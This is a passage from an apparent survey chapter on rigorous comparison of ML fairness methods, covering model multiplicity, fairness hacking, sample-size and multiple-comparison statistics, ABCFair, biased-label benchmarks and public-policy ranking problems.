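Suppose the bank trains five models, and four approve an applicant while one rejects her. The rejecting model disagrees with each of the other four, so six of the ten pairs of models agree, and self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 4 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. If 101 models split 50 to 51, self-consistency is 0.495, and the applicant's result is close to a coin toss. The formula does not use the label, so a set of models can have a self-consistency of 1 and all be wrong.

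With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5. Predictions on Adult were more consistent, with most people above 0.9, but the models agreed less about men than about women.

Cooper and colleagues then built an ensemble that can abstain from predicting. The "simple" version takes a majority vote of the 101 models but abstains on anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75, so at least 87 models have to agree. In the "super" version, each of the 101 voters is itself a majority-vote ensemble. This removes much of the disagreement before the final vote, so the super version abstains less.

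| Random forests | Abstentions | Error rate among people decided |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (non-white / white), single model | none | 36.9% / 35.9% |
| COMPAS, simple ensemble | 53.9% / 53.6% | 23.3% / 23.9% |
| COMPAS, super ensemble | 10.6% / 10.8% | 32.3% / 30.2% |
| Adult (women / men), single model | none | 9.0% / 21.2% |
| Adult, simple ensemble | 11.2% / 28.4% | 4.2% / 10.7% |
| Adult, super ensemble | 2.0% / 5.4% | 6.6% / 17.3% |

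The error rates fall largely because the ensembles skip the hard cases. On Adult, the error rate among the people the simple ensemble skipped was close to 40%. On COMPAS, the simple ensemble skips more than half of all defendants. Somebody still has to decide the skipped cases, and neither the accuracy nor the fairness scores cover those decisions.

### What remained after averaging

Cooper and colleagues concluded that most benchmark datasets are close to fair, even without a fairness method, once the variation between models is taken into account. For logistic regression on COMPAS, they report a gap in false positive rates of 2.1 percentage points for the average single model and 1.8 for the super ensemble. If they are right, the unfairness that many papers claimed to correct was mostly noise.

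But the published gaps use a different measure from the usual false positive and false negative rates. In the results tables, each group's false positive and false negative figures add up to its error rate (for non-white defendants, 14.7% + 18.3% = 33.0%), so both must be shares of the whole group. The paper defines the false positive rate as a share of only the people with the negative label, here those without a new arrest.

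The tables are enough to calculate false positive rates. The average model predicts rearrest for 45.3% of non-white defendants, correctly for 30.6% and wrongly for 14.7%. It misses another 18.3% who are rearrested, so the base rate is 48.9%. The false positive rate is the 14.7% wrongly predicted to be rearrested divided by the 51.1% who are not rearrested, or 29%. The same calculation gives 21% for white defendants.

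| Logistic regression on COMPAS | False positive gap, as published | False positive gap, converted | False negative gap, as published | False negative gap, converted | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 2.1 | 8 | 2.4 | 16 | 14.5 |
| Simple ensemble | 3.0 | 9 | 4.0 | 21 | 18.7 |
| Super ensemble | 1.8 | 7 | 2.8 | 18 | 15.6 |

These gaps are large, and averaging over models did not remove them. The demographic parity gap, which needs no conversion, grew with both ensembles. This is probably because arbitrary decisions affect both groups alike and so bring their rates closer together, much as Fairea's random overwriting does. Removing those decisions would then expose the systematic difference between the groups.

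The conversion can reverse a result. For random forests on Adult, the published false negative gap falls from 6.3 to 4.1 points with the simple ensemble, and men seem to be worse off. After conversion, the ensemble widens the gap from about 10 to 17 points, and women are worse off. The claim holds on some other datasets. On Taiwan Credit, which records defaults on credit card payments, logistic regression misses 77% of defaulters among women and 76% among men.

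The strongest conclusion, that fairness methods are often unnecessary, does not follow for COMPAS or Adult. Cooper and colleagues also ran no fairness methods in these experiments, so they could not compare such methods with plain averaging.

Their weaker conclusion, that a handful of models is poor evidence, stands. They trained 1,010 random forests on COMPAS. In one, false positives as a share of the group were 10.0 points higher for non-white defendants, and in another they were 3.8 points higher for white defendants. If a researcher happened to get the first forest as the baseline and then trained another with a fairness method that did nothing, the new model would probably have a much smaller gap, and the paper would report an improvement. Any earlier claim that rests on one or two runs is open to this doubt.

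Retraining is only part of the cause. The three models with the largest false positive gaps against non-white defendants all came from the same split, one of ten. This suggests that much of the extreme result comes from which people landed in that test set.

### One dataset, 61,440 models

Results vary with the researcher's own decisions as well as by chance. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, borrowed multiverse analysis from psychology. In this method, the researcher lists the plausible options at each step of preparing and analysing the data, then runs every combination, each called a "universe".

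They used ACSPublicCoverage, the folktables task about public health insurance, with race as the sensitive attribute, and varied nine design decisions:

- which of race and sex to leave out of the features (4 options);
- which small racial groups to drop from the training data (5);
- whether to scale numerical features (2);
- how to bin age (4) and income (4);
- how to encode categories (2);
- which of four types of model to train (4);
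- whether to stratify the split, which means forcing the training and test parts to have the same mix of labels, racial groups or both (4);
- where to put the cut-off between the two predictions (3).

Combining these gives 61,440 models. The equalized odds gap, measured as the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups, ranged from 0 to 1, the full possible range. The gap was only weakly correlated with predictive performance (0.15 with F1 score).

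Simson and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each decision explained. Stratification alone accounted for 37.5%, the combination of stratification and cut-off for another 31.3%, and the cut-off alone for 8.1%. No other decision or combination reached 1%. Surprisingly, a technical detail of the split mattered far more than the type of model. It is also odd that the cut-off at the 10% quantile gave the least fair models when the split was stratified by label, but the fairest on average under every other kind of split.

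The most likely explanation is the size of the groups. The smallest racial group makes up 0.01% of the data. In a dataset of 140,000 people, that would be 14 people, with perhaps three or four in the test set. If two of those have the favourable label, the group's true positive rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Since the score is the largest difference between any two groups, this group will often determine it. Each way of stratifying puts different people into the test set, so the apparent effect of stratification may mostly come from which three or four people were drawn. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five random seeds and found similar spreads and similar importance for each decision. This is also consistent with the explanation, because the split would matter under every seed even if a different option came out best each time.

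### Fairness hacking

The second half of the study keeps the models fixed and changes only how the researcher scores them. The 28 scoring methods combine two ways of grouping race (white people against everyone else, or all groups separately), the option to keep or exclude small groups, and seven test populations, such as Los Angeles only or citizens only. Applying them to all 61,440 models produces 1,720,320 scores.

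For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. Simson and colleagues chose one model as an example because its scores varied by a typical amount. It had a gap between groups of 0.638 when they tested it on everyone with all groups separate, and a gap of exactly 0 in another evaluation. An exact 0 is suspicious because it would arise, for instance, if everyone in the test area belonged to one group or if the model gave everyone the same answer.

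Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking", after "p-hacking", the practice of varying an analysis until a result becomes statistically significant. It means reporting only the measure, group or part of the data on which a model looks best. For example, the bank could report the loan model's equal opportunity gap of 0 and leave out its demographic parity gap of 0.20. Other researchers had already used the term for this kind of switching between measures, and *One Model Many Scores* showed that a developer can also choose among different scores on the same measure.

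This can also happen without any intent to deceive, as when a researcher tries three ways of grouping race and keeps the one that "works."

The proposed safeguard is to publish the whole distribution of scores with the system, so that a reader can see whether the reported one is typical. A regulator or customer could also ask for it. Simson and colleagues describe several levels of effort:

1. Write down the decisions and their alternatives, without computing anything.
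2. Score the finished model under every evaluation strategy. This is cheap because nobody has to retrain a model.
3. Run a random sample of the universes. A 1% sample reproduced the importance of the main decisions almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996 with the full analysis), though it ranked the minor ones poorly.
4. Run all of them.

They warn against using the results to pick the universe with the best score, which would be fairness hacking with more computing power.

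The spread from 0 to 1 overstates how far defensible choices can move a score. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding small groups, and included the option because published papers do it. Testing a statewide model only in San Francisco would also be hard to defend. A multiverse is only as informative as its list of options, and someone could manipulate that list too, for example by adding options that all give similar scores. Simson and colleagues studied one dataset and make no claim that stratification matters most elsewhere. Their study contains no fairness methods, but its approach could easily be used to compare them by running two methods in every universe and reporting the share of universes in which each one wins.

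### How many people a comparison needs

The smallest group in the test set limits what any comparison can detect. For the equal opportunity gap, only people with the favourable label count. If the true positive rate is t in both groups, and the test set has n_A and n_B people with the favourable label, the standard error of the gap is

standard error = √( t(1 − t)/n_A + t(1 − t)/n_B )

In the loan example, t is 0.60, n_A is 175 and n_B is 75, so the standard error is √(0.0014 + 0.0032) = 0.068. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, so the measured gap of 0 is compatible with a true gap of up to 0.13 in either direction. Group B contributes 70% of the variance, so even with unlimited data on group A, the standard error would fall only to 0.057.

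| Favourable labels in group B | Applicants in the test set | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1,000 | 0.068 | ± 0.13 |
| 300 | 4,000 | 0.034 | ± 0.07 |
| 1,200 | 16,000 | 0.017 | ± 0.03 |
| 4,800 | 64,000 | 0.008 | ± 0.02 |

Halving the sampling error requires four times as many people in the test set. Papers often report differences of one or two percentage points between methods, and a test set the size of German Credit is too small to establish differences that small in error rates.

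Most papers also report the absolute value of the gap, which biases it upward. If the loan model's true gap were zero, its measured gap would be positive on some test sets and negative on others, averaging zero, but the average absolute gap would be 0.054. A perfectly fair model therefore looks slightly unfair, especially on small test sets. Taking the largest gap among nine groups increases the bias. Researchers can avoid the problem by recording the signed gap in each run and taking absolute values, if at all, only after averaging.

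### Pairing the methods

Comparisons between methods can be more precise than the scores themselves if every method uses the same splits. A test set with unusually many hard cases in group B will raise both methods' gaps, and the extra difficulty cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other.

Suppose that two methods' gaps each vary with a standard deviation of 0.07 from one test set to the next, and that their correlation is 0.9 because they make many of the same mistakes. If each method had its own test sets, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 0.099 in a single run. On shared test sets it is

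√(2 × 0.07² × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.031

Testing both methods on the same splits can help as much as having ten times as much data. To get this benefit, the researcher has to subtract one method's score from the other's in each run and put an interval around the average difference. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores the pairing and can miss a real difference, since the intervals may overlap even when one method wins on nearly every split.

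With a single large test set, the bootstrap serves the same purpose. The researcher resamples the people in the test set many times, recomputes both methods' scores on each resample, and looks at the spread of the differences. This captures only the random variation in who ends up in the test set, because the trained models stay fixed.

### Why fifty splits are not fifty experiments

If each random test set holds a third of the same dataset, any two test sets share about a third of their members, and any two training sets share about two thirds. The runs are therefore not independent, but the usual formula for uncertainty, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, assumes they are. A researcher could make this estimate of uncertainty as small as desired by splitting the same 1,000 people enough times, without learning anything more about people outside the dataset.

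Nadeau and Bengio proposed a widely used correction. With J splits, it replaces 1/J in the variance of the average difference with

1/J + (size of test set)/(size of training set)

For ten splits with a third of the data held out for testing, this is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.1 without the correction, so the corrected standard error is about 2.4 times the naive one. Suppose that method M's gap is smaller than its rival's by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across the ten splits. The naive standard error is 0.006, so the difference is more than three standard errors and looks secure. The corrected standard error is 0.015, so the difference could easily be chance. With 50 splits of the same proportions, as many as Chen and colleagues ran in 2022, the corrected standard error is about 5 times the naive one. The correction is only approximate, but it is better than ignoring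 the overlap between splits.

Changing the random seed does not always create a new test set. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), a study of planning with language models, used three seeds on very small sets of problems, and two of the seeds selected identical test problems. The results for those two differed by 1.5 points, which came from training alone. The third seed, with other test problems, differed by 11.0 points. The choice of test problems mattered four to seven times as much as training noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the reverse when it fine-tuned a language model with different seeds and kept the data and settings fixed. The variance from training was about twice the variance from sampling test questions. Neither study concerns fairness, but together they are a good reason to vary the split and the training seed separately, since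 nobody can know beforehand which will matter more.

### How many runs

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measures how much the gap between speaker groups varies when the same speech model configuration is trained with six seeds. For ethnicity, the standard deviation of a normalised gap was 0.108. Two systems trained once each would therefore have to differ by 0.30 before the difference exceeds what seeds alone produce. That threshold is 2.77 times the standard deviation, where 2.77 is 1.96 (for 95% confidence) times √2 (because both systems vary).

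The same logic gives the number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference d with 80% probability:

runs ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / d)²

The study estimates that detecting a difference of 0.5 on a second disparity measure takes five seeds for ethnicity and 94 for accent. These counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the standard deviations behind them come from just six runs. According to the study, 94 is more seeds than anyone will train.

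The formula also works for tabular data. In the Fair Fairness Benchmark, the plain model's demographic parity gap had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on Adult and 3.5 points on COMPAS. To detect a two-point difference between methods with unpaired runs, a researcher would need two runs on Adult and about 49 on COMPAS. Pairing would considerably reduce the number needed on COMPAS. However, because the splits overlap, even 49 runs would give less statistical power than the formula predicts.

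### Many comparisons at once

A paper that compares its new method with five rivals on four datasets makes 20 comparisons. If the new method were no better than any of them, and the tests were independent with a 5% chance of a false alarm each, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each comparison needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Holm's version always detects at least as many differences, and usually more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Both corrections remain valid when the tests share data, as they nearly always do here.

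For a large benchmark, the expected number of false alarms is often more useful. Chen and colleagues scored 938 combinations of method, task and model on four fairness measures, which makes 3,752 tests. At the 5% level, about 190 would be significant even if no method had any effect, and about half of those would look like improvements. This is small beside the 46% of cases in which they found improved fairness, so false alarms have little effect on the overall figure, but a single cell picked out of their tables could be one.

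A test that finds no difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good, because there may be too little data to detect a difference. To claim a tie, a researcher should state beforehand how large a difference would matter, say one percentage point of accuracy, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction.

### Reporting every run

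Readers can judge this variation only if they can see the individual runs. An unexplained "±" after an average could mean the standard deviation, the standard error or an interval, and these can differ by a factor of three or more with ten runs. Publishing every method's score on every split, along with the seeds, lets others compute the paired differences. Runs that crashed or produced a constant prediction belong in the published results too.

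Rankings in other fields have the same problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined 34 metrics for tools that extract interpretable features from neural networks. Only nine of the metrics ranked the same tool first under all three training seeds.

*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* reports its results cautiously. It tests a fairness penalty on two small datasets that record how long people go before some event, with five seeds each. As the penalty grew, the average unfairness score fell on both datasets. On one of them, predictive performance also seemed to improve a great deal, with the share of pairs of people that the model put in the right order rising from 0.46, which is worse than guessing, to 0.59. The paper does not conclude from this that fairness improves accuracy. It notes that the performance figure varied a lot between splits, and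 bases its conclusion on the trend in the unfairness score.

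## ABCFair: matching the problem setting and testing on less biased labels

Running every method on the same splits removes much of the noise from a comparison, but it doesn't make methods built for different tasks comparable. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) point out in *ABCFair* that earlier benchmarks mostly looked for the best method on each dataset. Users, however, have requirements that rule out many methods regardless of their scores. These concern the stage at which a method intervenes, how it divides people into groups, which definition of fairness it targets and what kind of output it produces. A benchmark that ignores any of these requirements can rank methods against each other even though they were built for different tasks.

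### Four ways to set different tasks

Suppose group-specific thresholds give the bank an accuracy of 0.84 at a demographic parity gap of 0.10, and training on repaired data gives 0.82 at the same gap. The thresholds are more accurate, but this ranking matters only to a lender that controls the whole process and is allowed to use each applicant's group when it decides. A company that sells credit data can change only the data, because its customers train the models, and a bank that buys a finished scoring model can change only the decisions.

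Groups come in three formats. A binary format has two groups. A categorical format has any number, and they can be intersections such as Black women. A parallel format takes several attributes, such as sex and race, and requires fairness on each one separately. If a bank has four equally sized groups of applicants and approves 40% of white men, 20% of white women, 20% of Black men and 40% of Black women, it approves 30% of each sex and 30% of each race. A method built for the parallel format then has nothing to correct, while a method built for intersections has to close a gap of 20 points and will usually lose accuracy doing so. If a benchmark measures only the gap between men and women, both methods score zero, and any loss of accuracy makes the second one look worse.

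The definition of fairness causes a similar problem. The loan model has no equal opportunity gap, so a method that targets equal opportunity should leave it alone, and a benchmark that measures demographic parity would report that the method failed. ABCFair also measures gaps as ratios. It divides each group's rate by the overall rate and takes the largest departure from 1:

violation = largest value of |group's rate / overall rate − 1|

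The loan model approves 30% of group A, 10% of group B and 20% overall, so its violation is 0.5. Suppose two other models are each applied to two equally large groups. The first approves 52% of one group and 50% of the other, and the second approves 4% and 2%. Both have a demographic parity gap of two percentage points, but their violations are 0.02 and 0.33.

The last requirement is the type of output, since some methods produce yes-or-no decisions and others produce scores for a person to consult. Researchers usually judge scores by AUROC, the probability that a random person with the favourable label gets a higher score than a random person without it, with ties counting as half. Method F, the invented in-processing method whose scores fell into three bands, has an AUROC of 0.83. If the benchmark receives only the decisions from F and treats them as scores of 0 and 1, F's AUROC drops to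 0.78. A rival with an AUROC of 0.80 would lose to F in the first case and beat it in the second, although F is the same model.

### Ten methods under one setting at a time

ABCFair's software has three parts. The first loads a dataset and gives the method group labels in the chosen format, while keeping the other formats for evaluation. The second wraps the fairness method, which can change the data, the training loop or the finished model's output. The third computes every fairness measure for every group format, on both scores and decisions. The user fixes the problem setting, sets a limit on the fairness violation, and looks for the method that performs best within that limit.

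Defrance and colleagues compared four pre-processing methods, five in-processing methods and one post-processing method. The post-processing method was Cruz and Hardt's relaxed thresholds, listed under the name of their software, Error Parity. They used the five folktables tasks and a small dataset about school students, scored each method on seven fairness definitions, and averaged the results over five seeds, each with its own split. Only two of the ten methods can handle parallel groups directly, and both come from fairret, a package by the same three researchers who wrote ABCFair.

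The main tables cover ACSPublicCoverage, the public health insurance task, where the plain neural network had an AUROC of 81.2% and an accuracy of 78.8%. The figures below are for demographic parity with parallel groups by sex, age and race.

| Method | AUROC of scores | Accuracy of decisions, violation at most 0.10 | At most 0.30 | At most 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairret with a KL penalty | 81.2% | Limit not met | Limit not met | 78.9% |
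| Error Parity | 68.0% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 65.1% to 71.1% | 49.6% | 72.3% | 72.3% |

Which of the first two methods ranks higher depends on whether they are judged on scores or decisions. On scores, the fairret method lost nothing, and Error Parity was about 13 points worse. On decisions, Error Parity met the two strict limits with little loss of accuracy, and the fairret method met neither. Error Parity's AUROC is probably poor largely because, as in the example of F, the benchmark scores its decisions as a ranking. The first column is not relevant to a lender that needs decisions.

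Exponentiated gradient did badly in both. Cruz and Hardt had found it among the best fairness methods on the same census tasks, so the 72.3% probably reflects the underlying network or the settings. Defrance and colleagues chose the network size, learning rate and training time for the plain model and reused them for every method, which favours methods that don't change training.

ABCFair also reports that finer group formats consistently lead to larger violations. This is mostly arithmetic, because a group's approval rate is an average over its subgroups, so at least one subgroup must be at least as far from the overall rate as the group is. One caption breaks this rule. It gives the plain model's decisions a violation of 0.31 for intersections and 0.50 for the coarser parallel groups, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

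LAFTR and Prejudice Remover cannot target equal opportunity, but they still reduced violations of it with a modest loss of AUROC. The pre-processing methods rarely met the strictest limits under any fairness definition, so a user who wants a strict limit has a reason to avoid them, at least with this network.

### Changing ten labels

All these scores treat the recorded labels as correct. If the labels are unfair to one group, correcting the unfairness lowers a method's accuracy score.

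Suppose that ten of the rejected applicants in group B would have repaid, although the bank's records list them as defaulters. Method C approves exactly these ten people. Method D approves ten other rejected applicants in B, who would default.

| Model | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on corrected labels | Equal opportunity gap on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
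| Original | 0.20 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.840 | 0.850 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.840 | 0.830 | 0.07 |

On the recorded labels, C and D are indistinguishable, and both seem to lose one point of accuracy and gain two points of parity. On the corrected labels, C is the best of the three models and D is the worst. Changing ten of the 1,000 labels is enough to reverse the ranking of C and the original model.

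### When a fairness constraint can raise accuracy

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argued that researchers blame biased labels for unfairness when designing methods but ignore that bias when testing them. They tested classifiers on simulated data, where they knew the true labels, and on COMPAS, where they treated the recorded labels as true and then added bias. Fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when scored against the biased labels but were more accurate when scored against the true ones, where their lead over the plain classifier grew with the amount of label bias.

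The result depends on an assumption that Wick and colleagues state as "we're all equal", meaning that the true label is unrelated to the sensitive attribute. COMPAS does not satisfy it, so they also made a version in which they removed people until both groups had the same base rate. On the unadjusted version, enforcing equal approval rates lowered accuracy even on the "true" labels, and raised it only once they had added a lot of bias.

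They also simulated selection bias by including too few people from one group with the favourable label in the training sample, while holding label bias at 20%. Two fairness methods overcorrected, favouring that group on the full population, because they had equalised approval rates on a sample that made the group look worse than it was. A third method, which penalises unequal approval rates on extra unlabelled data, stayed close to parity. But the simulated unlabelled data had no selection bias, and a referee quoted in NeurIPS's reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called the assumption of fair unlabelled data a critical limitation.

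Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can undo label bias completely. In their model, the best possible classifier approves the same share of both groups and is wrong about a fraction η of people in each. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and a biased process records a random fraction ν of B's favourable labels as unfavourable. Training on these data for the lowest error under an equal opportunity constraint gives the best possible classifier for the true labels, provided that

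(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

When r = 1/3, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, 80% of the people in B whom the best classifier would approve deserve the favourable label, but only 40% still have it in the records. Training without the constraint therefore produces a classifier that rejects everybody in B. Under the constraint, a classifier that rejects everybody in B must also reject everybody in A, which is far too inaccurate on the two thirds of the data that are sound. The left side of the condition is 0.33, so the constraint recovers the best classifier.

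Equal opportunity works because random mislabelling does not change the best classifier's true positive rate. Suppose 100 people in B deserve approval and the classifier approves 80 of them. If a random half of the 100 are mislabelled as undeserving, 50 are still labelled as deserving, and the classifier approves about 40 of those, which is still 80%. Its false positive rate does change, because the other 40 or so deserving people it approves now count as mistakes, so equalized odds rules out the best classifier. Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity also fails, but in their model it fails only when people are missing from the data. Mislabelling alone doesn't change whom the best classifier approves, so it still approves equal shares of both groups, and their argument works for demographic parity under the same condition.

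The theorem assumes equal base rates, purely random mislabelling and unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends it to arbitrary data distributions and types of classifier, as long as the most accurate classifier is fair and satisfies a robustness condition. The remedy also has to fit the kind of bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) reanalyses the experiments by Wick and colleagues and concludes that reweighting deals with selection bias but not label bias.

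### Exam results and guesses about them

Real datasets with both a biased and a fairer label are rare. Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders made one in 2023, which Lenders describes in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (2024). They started with records of 856 secondary school students, half of them girls, and treated passing a final exam as the fair label. For the biased label, they recruited people online and asked each of them to rank eight students and guess their grades from profiles that included study time, alcohol consumption and a name that revealed the student's sex.

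| | Girls (428) | Boys (428) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84% | 81% |
| Passed according to the participants | 76% | 58% |
| Passed, but participants had them failing | 54 students | 105 students |

Lenders trained models on the guesses with four fairness methods and tested them on both the guesses and the exam results. On the guesses, massaging and the reductions method seemed to make good trade-offs. On the exam results, they still narrowed the gap between boys and girls but lost accuracy compared with using no fairness method, as method D does. Lenders calls this window dressing. Situation testing, which looks for students whose label differs from those of similar students in the other group, did well with logistic regression but less well with other models.

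Defrance and colleagues used the same data in ABCFair. The methods showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when scored on the guesses. When they were scored on the exam results instead, accuracy rose along with fairness, and the methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse. The drop in those methods agrees with Lenders, but the rise in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the accuracy that massaging and the reductions method lost in Lenders's tests. The two studies used different models and mostly different methods. Small differences between methods could also be chance, because with 856 students the standard error of an accuracy of 0.75 is about 1.5 percentage points, even if every student serves once as a test case.

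A simpler reason for care with this dataset is that almost any change that makes a model pass more students can raise fairness and accuracy together, whether or not it identifies the students the participants underrated. A model that passed everybody would have no gap and would be right about 82.6% of the exam results, compared with 78.6% for the participants' own labels. Of the 180 boys the participants predicted would fail, 105 passed, so switching some of them to a pass at random would improve accuracy. A study on these data should report passing everybody as a baseline.

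### Are the fairer labels fair?

A benchmark with two labels still depends on the second label being fair, and someone has to justify that. Lenders gives three reasons to trust the exam results: every student sat the exam, teachers usually mark with fixed criteria, and girls and boys passed at nearly the same rate. The first is an advantage over loan data, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The third is close to circular, because it uses equal pass rates as evidence of fairness, and the benchmark then rewards methods for producing equal pass rates. Lenders also acknowledges that exam results can reflect unequal help at home or money for tutors.

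The biased labels have limits too. The participants were not teachers, and Lenders and Calders first showed some of them material suggesting that boys do worse at school, to trigger stereotypes. The resulting bias is more realistic than bias created by flipping labels at random, but it wasn't sampled from real school decisions.

Lenders makes the opposite complaint about simulated bias. Researchers who flip labels at random ignore that discrimination depends on a person's other characteristics, and developers may simulate the same bias that their method removes. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, in *Fault Lines*, criticise research on label errors for concentrating on random ones. Blum and Stangl's theorem also relies on random errors. If the biased process mislabelled mainly B's strongest applicants, the best classifier's true positive rate for B on the recorded labels would fall, and the equal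 opportunity constraint would rule it out.

Simulation can still show how much a ranking depends on the kind of bias. Legast and colleagues added one type of bias at a time to student records, tested eight pre- and post-processing methods under each type, and scored them on the original records. To add label bias, they lowered one group's scores and recomputed who passed. For what they call malicious selection, they deleted passing students from one group and failing students from the other.

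On a dataset of 7,040 online students, the version of reject option classification that targets demographic parity was one of the two best methods under label bias, although it looked poor on the biased test labels. Under malicious selection, the same method turned the bias against the other group. Reweighting and deleting the sensitive attribute each improved both fairness and accuracy under malicious selection, but deleting the attribute lost a lot of accuracy under label bias. The best method for this dataset therefore depends on how the dataset became biased, which nobody knows for certain with real data.

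Legast and colleagues explicitly assume that their original records represent a fair world. They chose datasets in which groups pass at nearly equal rates, so the experiments cover only cases where "we're all equal" roughly holds, unlike the test by Wick and colleagues on the unadjusted COMPAS data.

### Several attributes at once

Most of the comparisons so far used one sensitive attribute at a time, which can miss disparities between subgroups. In a COMPAS example from *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), a penalty that equalised predictions between two ethnic groups left gaps between subgroups defined by both sex and ethnicity. Only a penalty covering all the attributes brought the predicted rates of every subgroup close together. The example concerns average predictions, so it provides little evidence about how much the stronger penalty reduces accuracy.

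Methods for intersectional groups often report perfect fairness, and readers should check whether the models give everyone the same prediction. *APFEx* (2025), which trains models under intersectional constraints, reports gaps of exactly zero on Adult with an accuracy of 0.7603. Predicting a low income for everybody also has no gaps and scores about 0.76. On a criminal justice dataset, the accuracies of the intersectional versions range from 0.4578 to 0.5422. These two numbers add up to exactly 1, as they would if one model gave every defendant the same answer and the other gave every defendant the opposite answer. The models seem to be ignoring the input features, though the paper attributes the loss of accuracy to an inherent trade-off in the data. Including the accuracy of a constant prediction in the results table would have made this obvious.

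The other difficulty is that splitting people by three or four attributes quickly produces groups with only a few members. When ABCFair forms intersections, it merges the smaller racial groups and splits age into two groups. This makes the estimates more stable but hides differences within the merged groups. The parallel format avoids tiny groups, but it can't detect the pattern in the earlier example, where Black women and white men do well and the other two groups do badly.

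Recent benchmarks for language models address the same question. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) starts with test questions that mention one attribute, such as gender, and adds others while keeping the task the same, so testers can choose which combinations to examine. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and cautions that differences in a model's behaviour across combined groups capture only a narrow part of what scholars mean by intersectionality. Neither paper compares methods for training fair classifiers, but varying attribute combinations while keeping the task fixed would also suit tabular benchmarks.

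### BiMi Sheets

To match methods to a setting, a researcher first has to find out what each method can do. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of 20 methods from five toolkits. For 13 methods, they found no statement of which kinds of groups the method handles. These included GerryFair, which is designed for fairness across many overlapping subgroups. Other facts were scattered across reference pages and example notebooks, or only an expert could work them out.

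A BiMi Sheet (short for "bias mitigation") is a standard information page about one implementation of one method. It has six parts:

- metadata, such as the authors, version and licence;
- a description of the method, with the prediction tasks and types of data it suits;
- its place in the pipeline and the models it works with;
- the type of fairness, including the definition, the format of the groups (binary, categorical, parallel or numerical) and whether the method guarantees a fairness level, lets the user tune it or does neither;
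- constraints of the software;
- the datasets on which someone has tested it.

Every part of a sheet except the metadata combines fixed labels, which make methods searchable, with free text for details. For example, reweighting is a pre-processing method and in principle works with any model, but the AIF360 toolkit's version needs a model that accepts weighted training examples. A website hosts the sheets and had 24 at launch.

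With such a sheet for each of ABCFair's ten methods, a reader could have predicted that Error Parity would do badly on scores. The sheets cover three of the four requirements well, but the fourth, the form of the output, has no label, so whoever writes the sheet has to mention it under the prediction task or in the free text. The sheets also don't record how much tuning a method needs, or what kind of bias in the data it can correct, the factor that made the largest difference in the experiments by Legast and colleagues. The format's developers expect to revise the labels as new methods appear, and warn that good documentation doesn't make a method suitable for a new context.

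## Comparisons on real public-policy problems

When a programme has a fixed number of places, public agencies often use a model to rank the people who might need one. Most benchmarks leave this problem out. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) measured how much accuracy agencies lose on four such problems by making the rankings fair. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) ran a wider range of fairness methods on the same four problems.

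### Four programmes with too few places

Three of the problems come from the researchers' own work with governments. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health care to former jail inmates before they were jailed again. San José's housing inspectors needed to decide which apartment buildings to visit first. El Salvador's education ministry could support only some of the students likely to leave school. The fourth uses public data from DonorsChoose, a US charity website where teachers ask for money for classroom supplies, so that others could rerun at least one of the experiments. The researchers had no partnership with DonorsChoose and invented a service that would help requests unlikely to be funded.

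| Problem | Outcome to predict | Records | Share with the outcome | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach | New jail booking within 12 months | 61,192 people | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspection | Violation within a year | 4,593 properties | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School dropout | Not returning the next year | 801,242 students | 25% | 10,000 | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
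| Crowdfunding | Request not fully funded within 4 months | 210,310 requests | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer and richer schools |

An agency with k places selects the k cases with the highest scores. Precision at k is the share of those cases that turn out to have the outcome, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. Both papers measure fairness by dividing one group's recall by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means equal recall. They use recall because these programmes offer help, and the worst mistake is to miss someone who needs it. For a punitive decision, such as denying bail, the papers would measure false positives instead.

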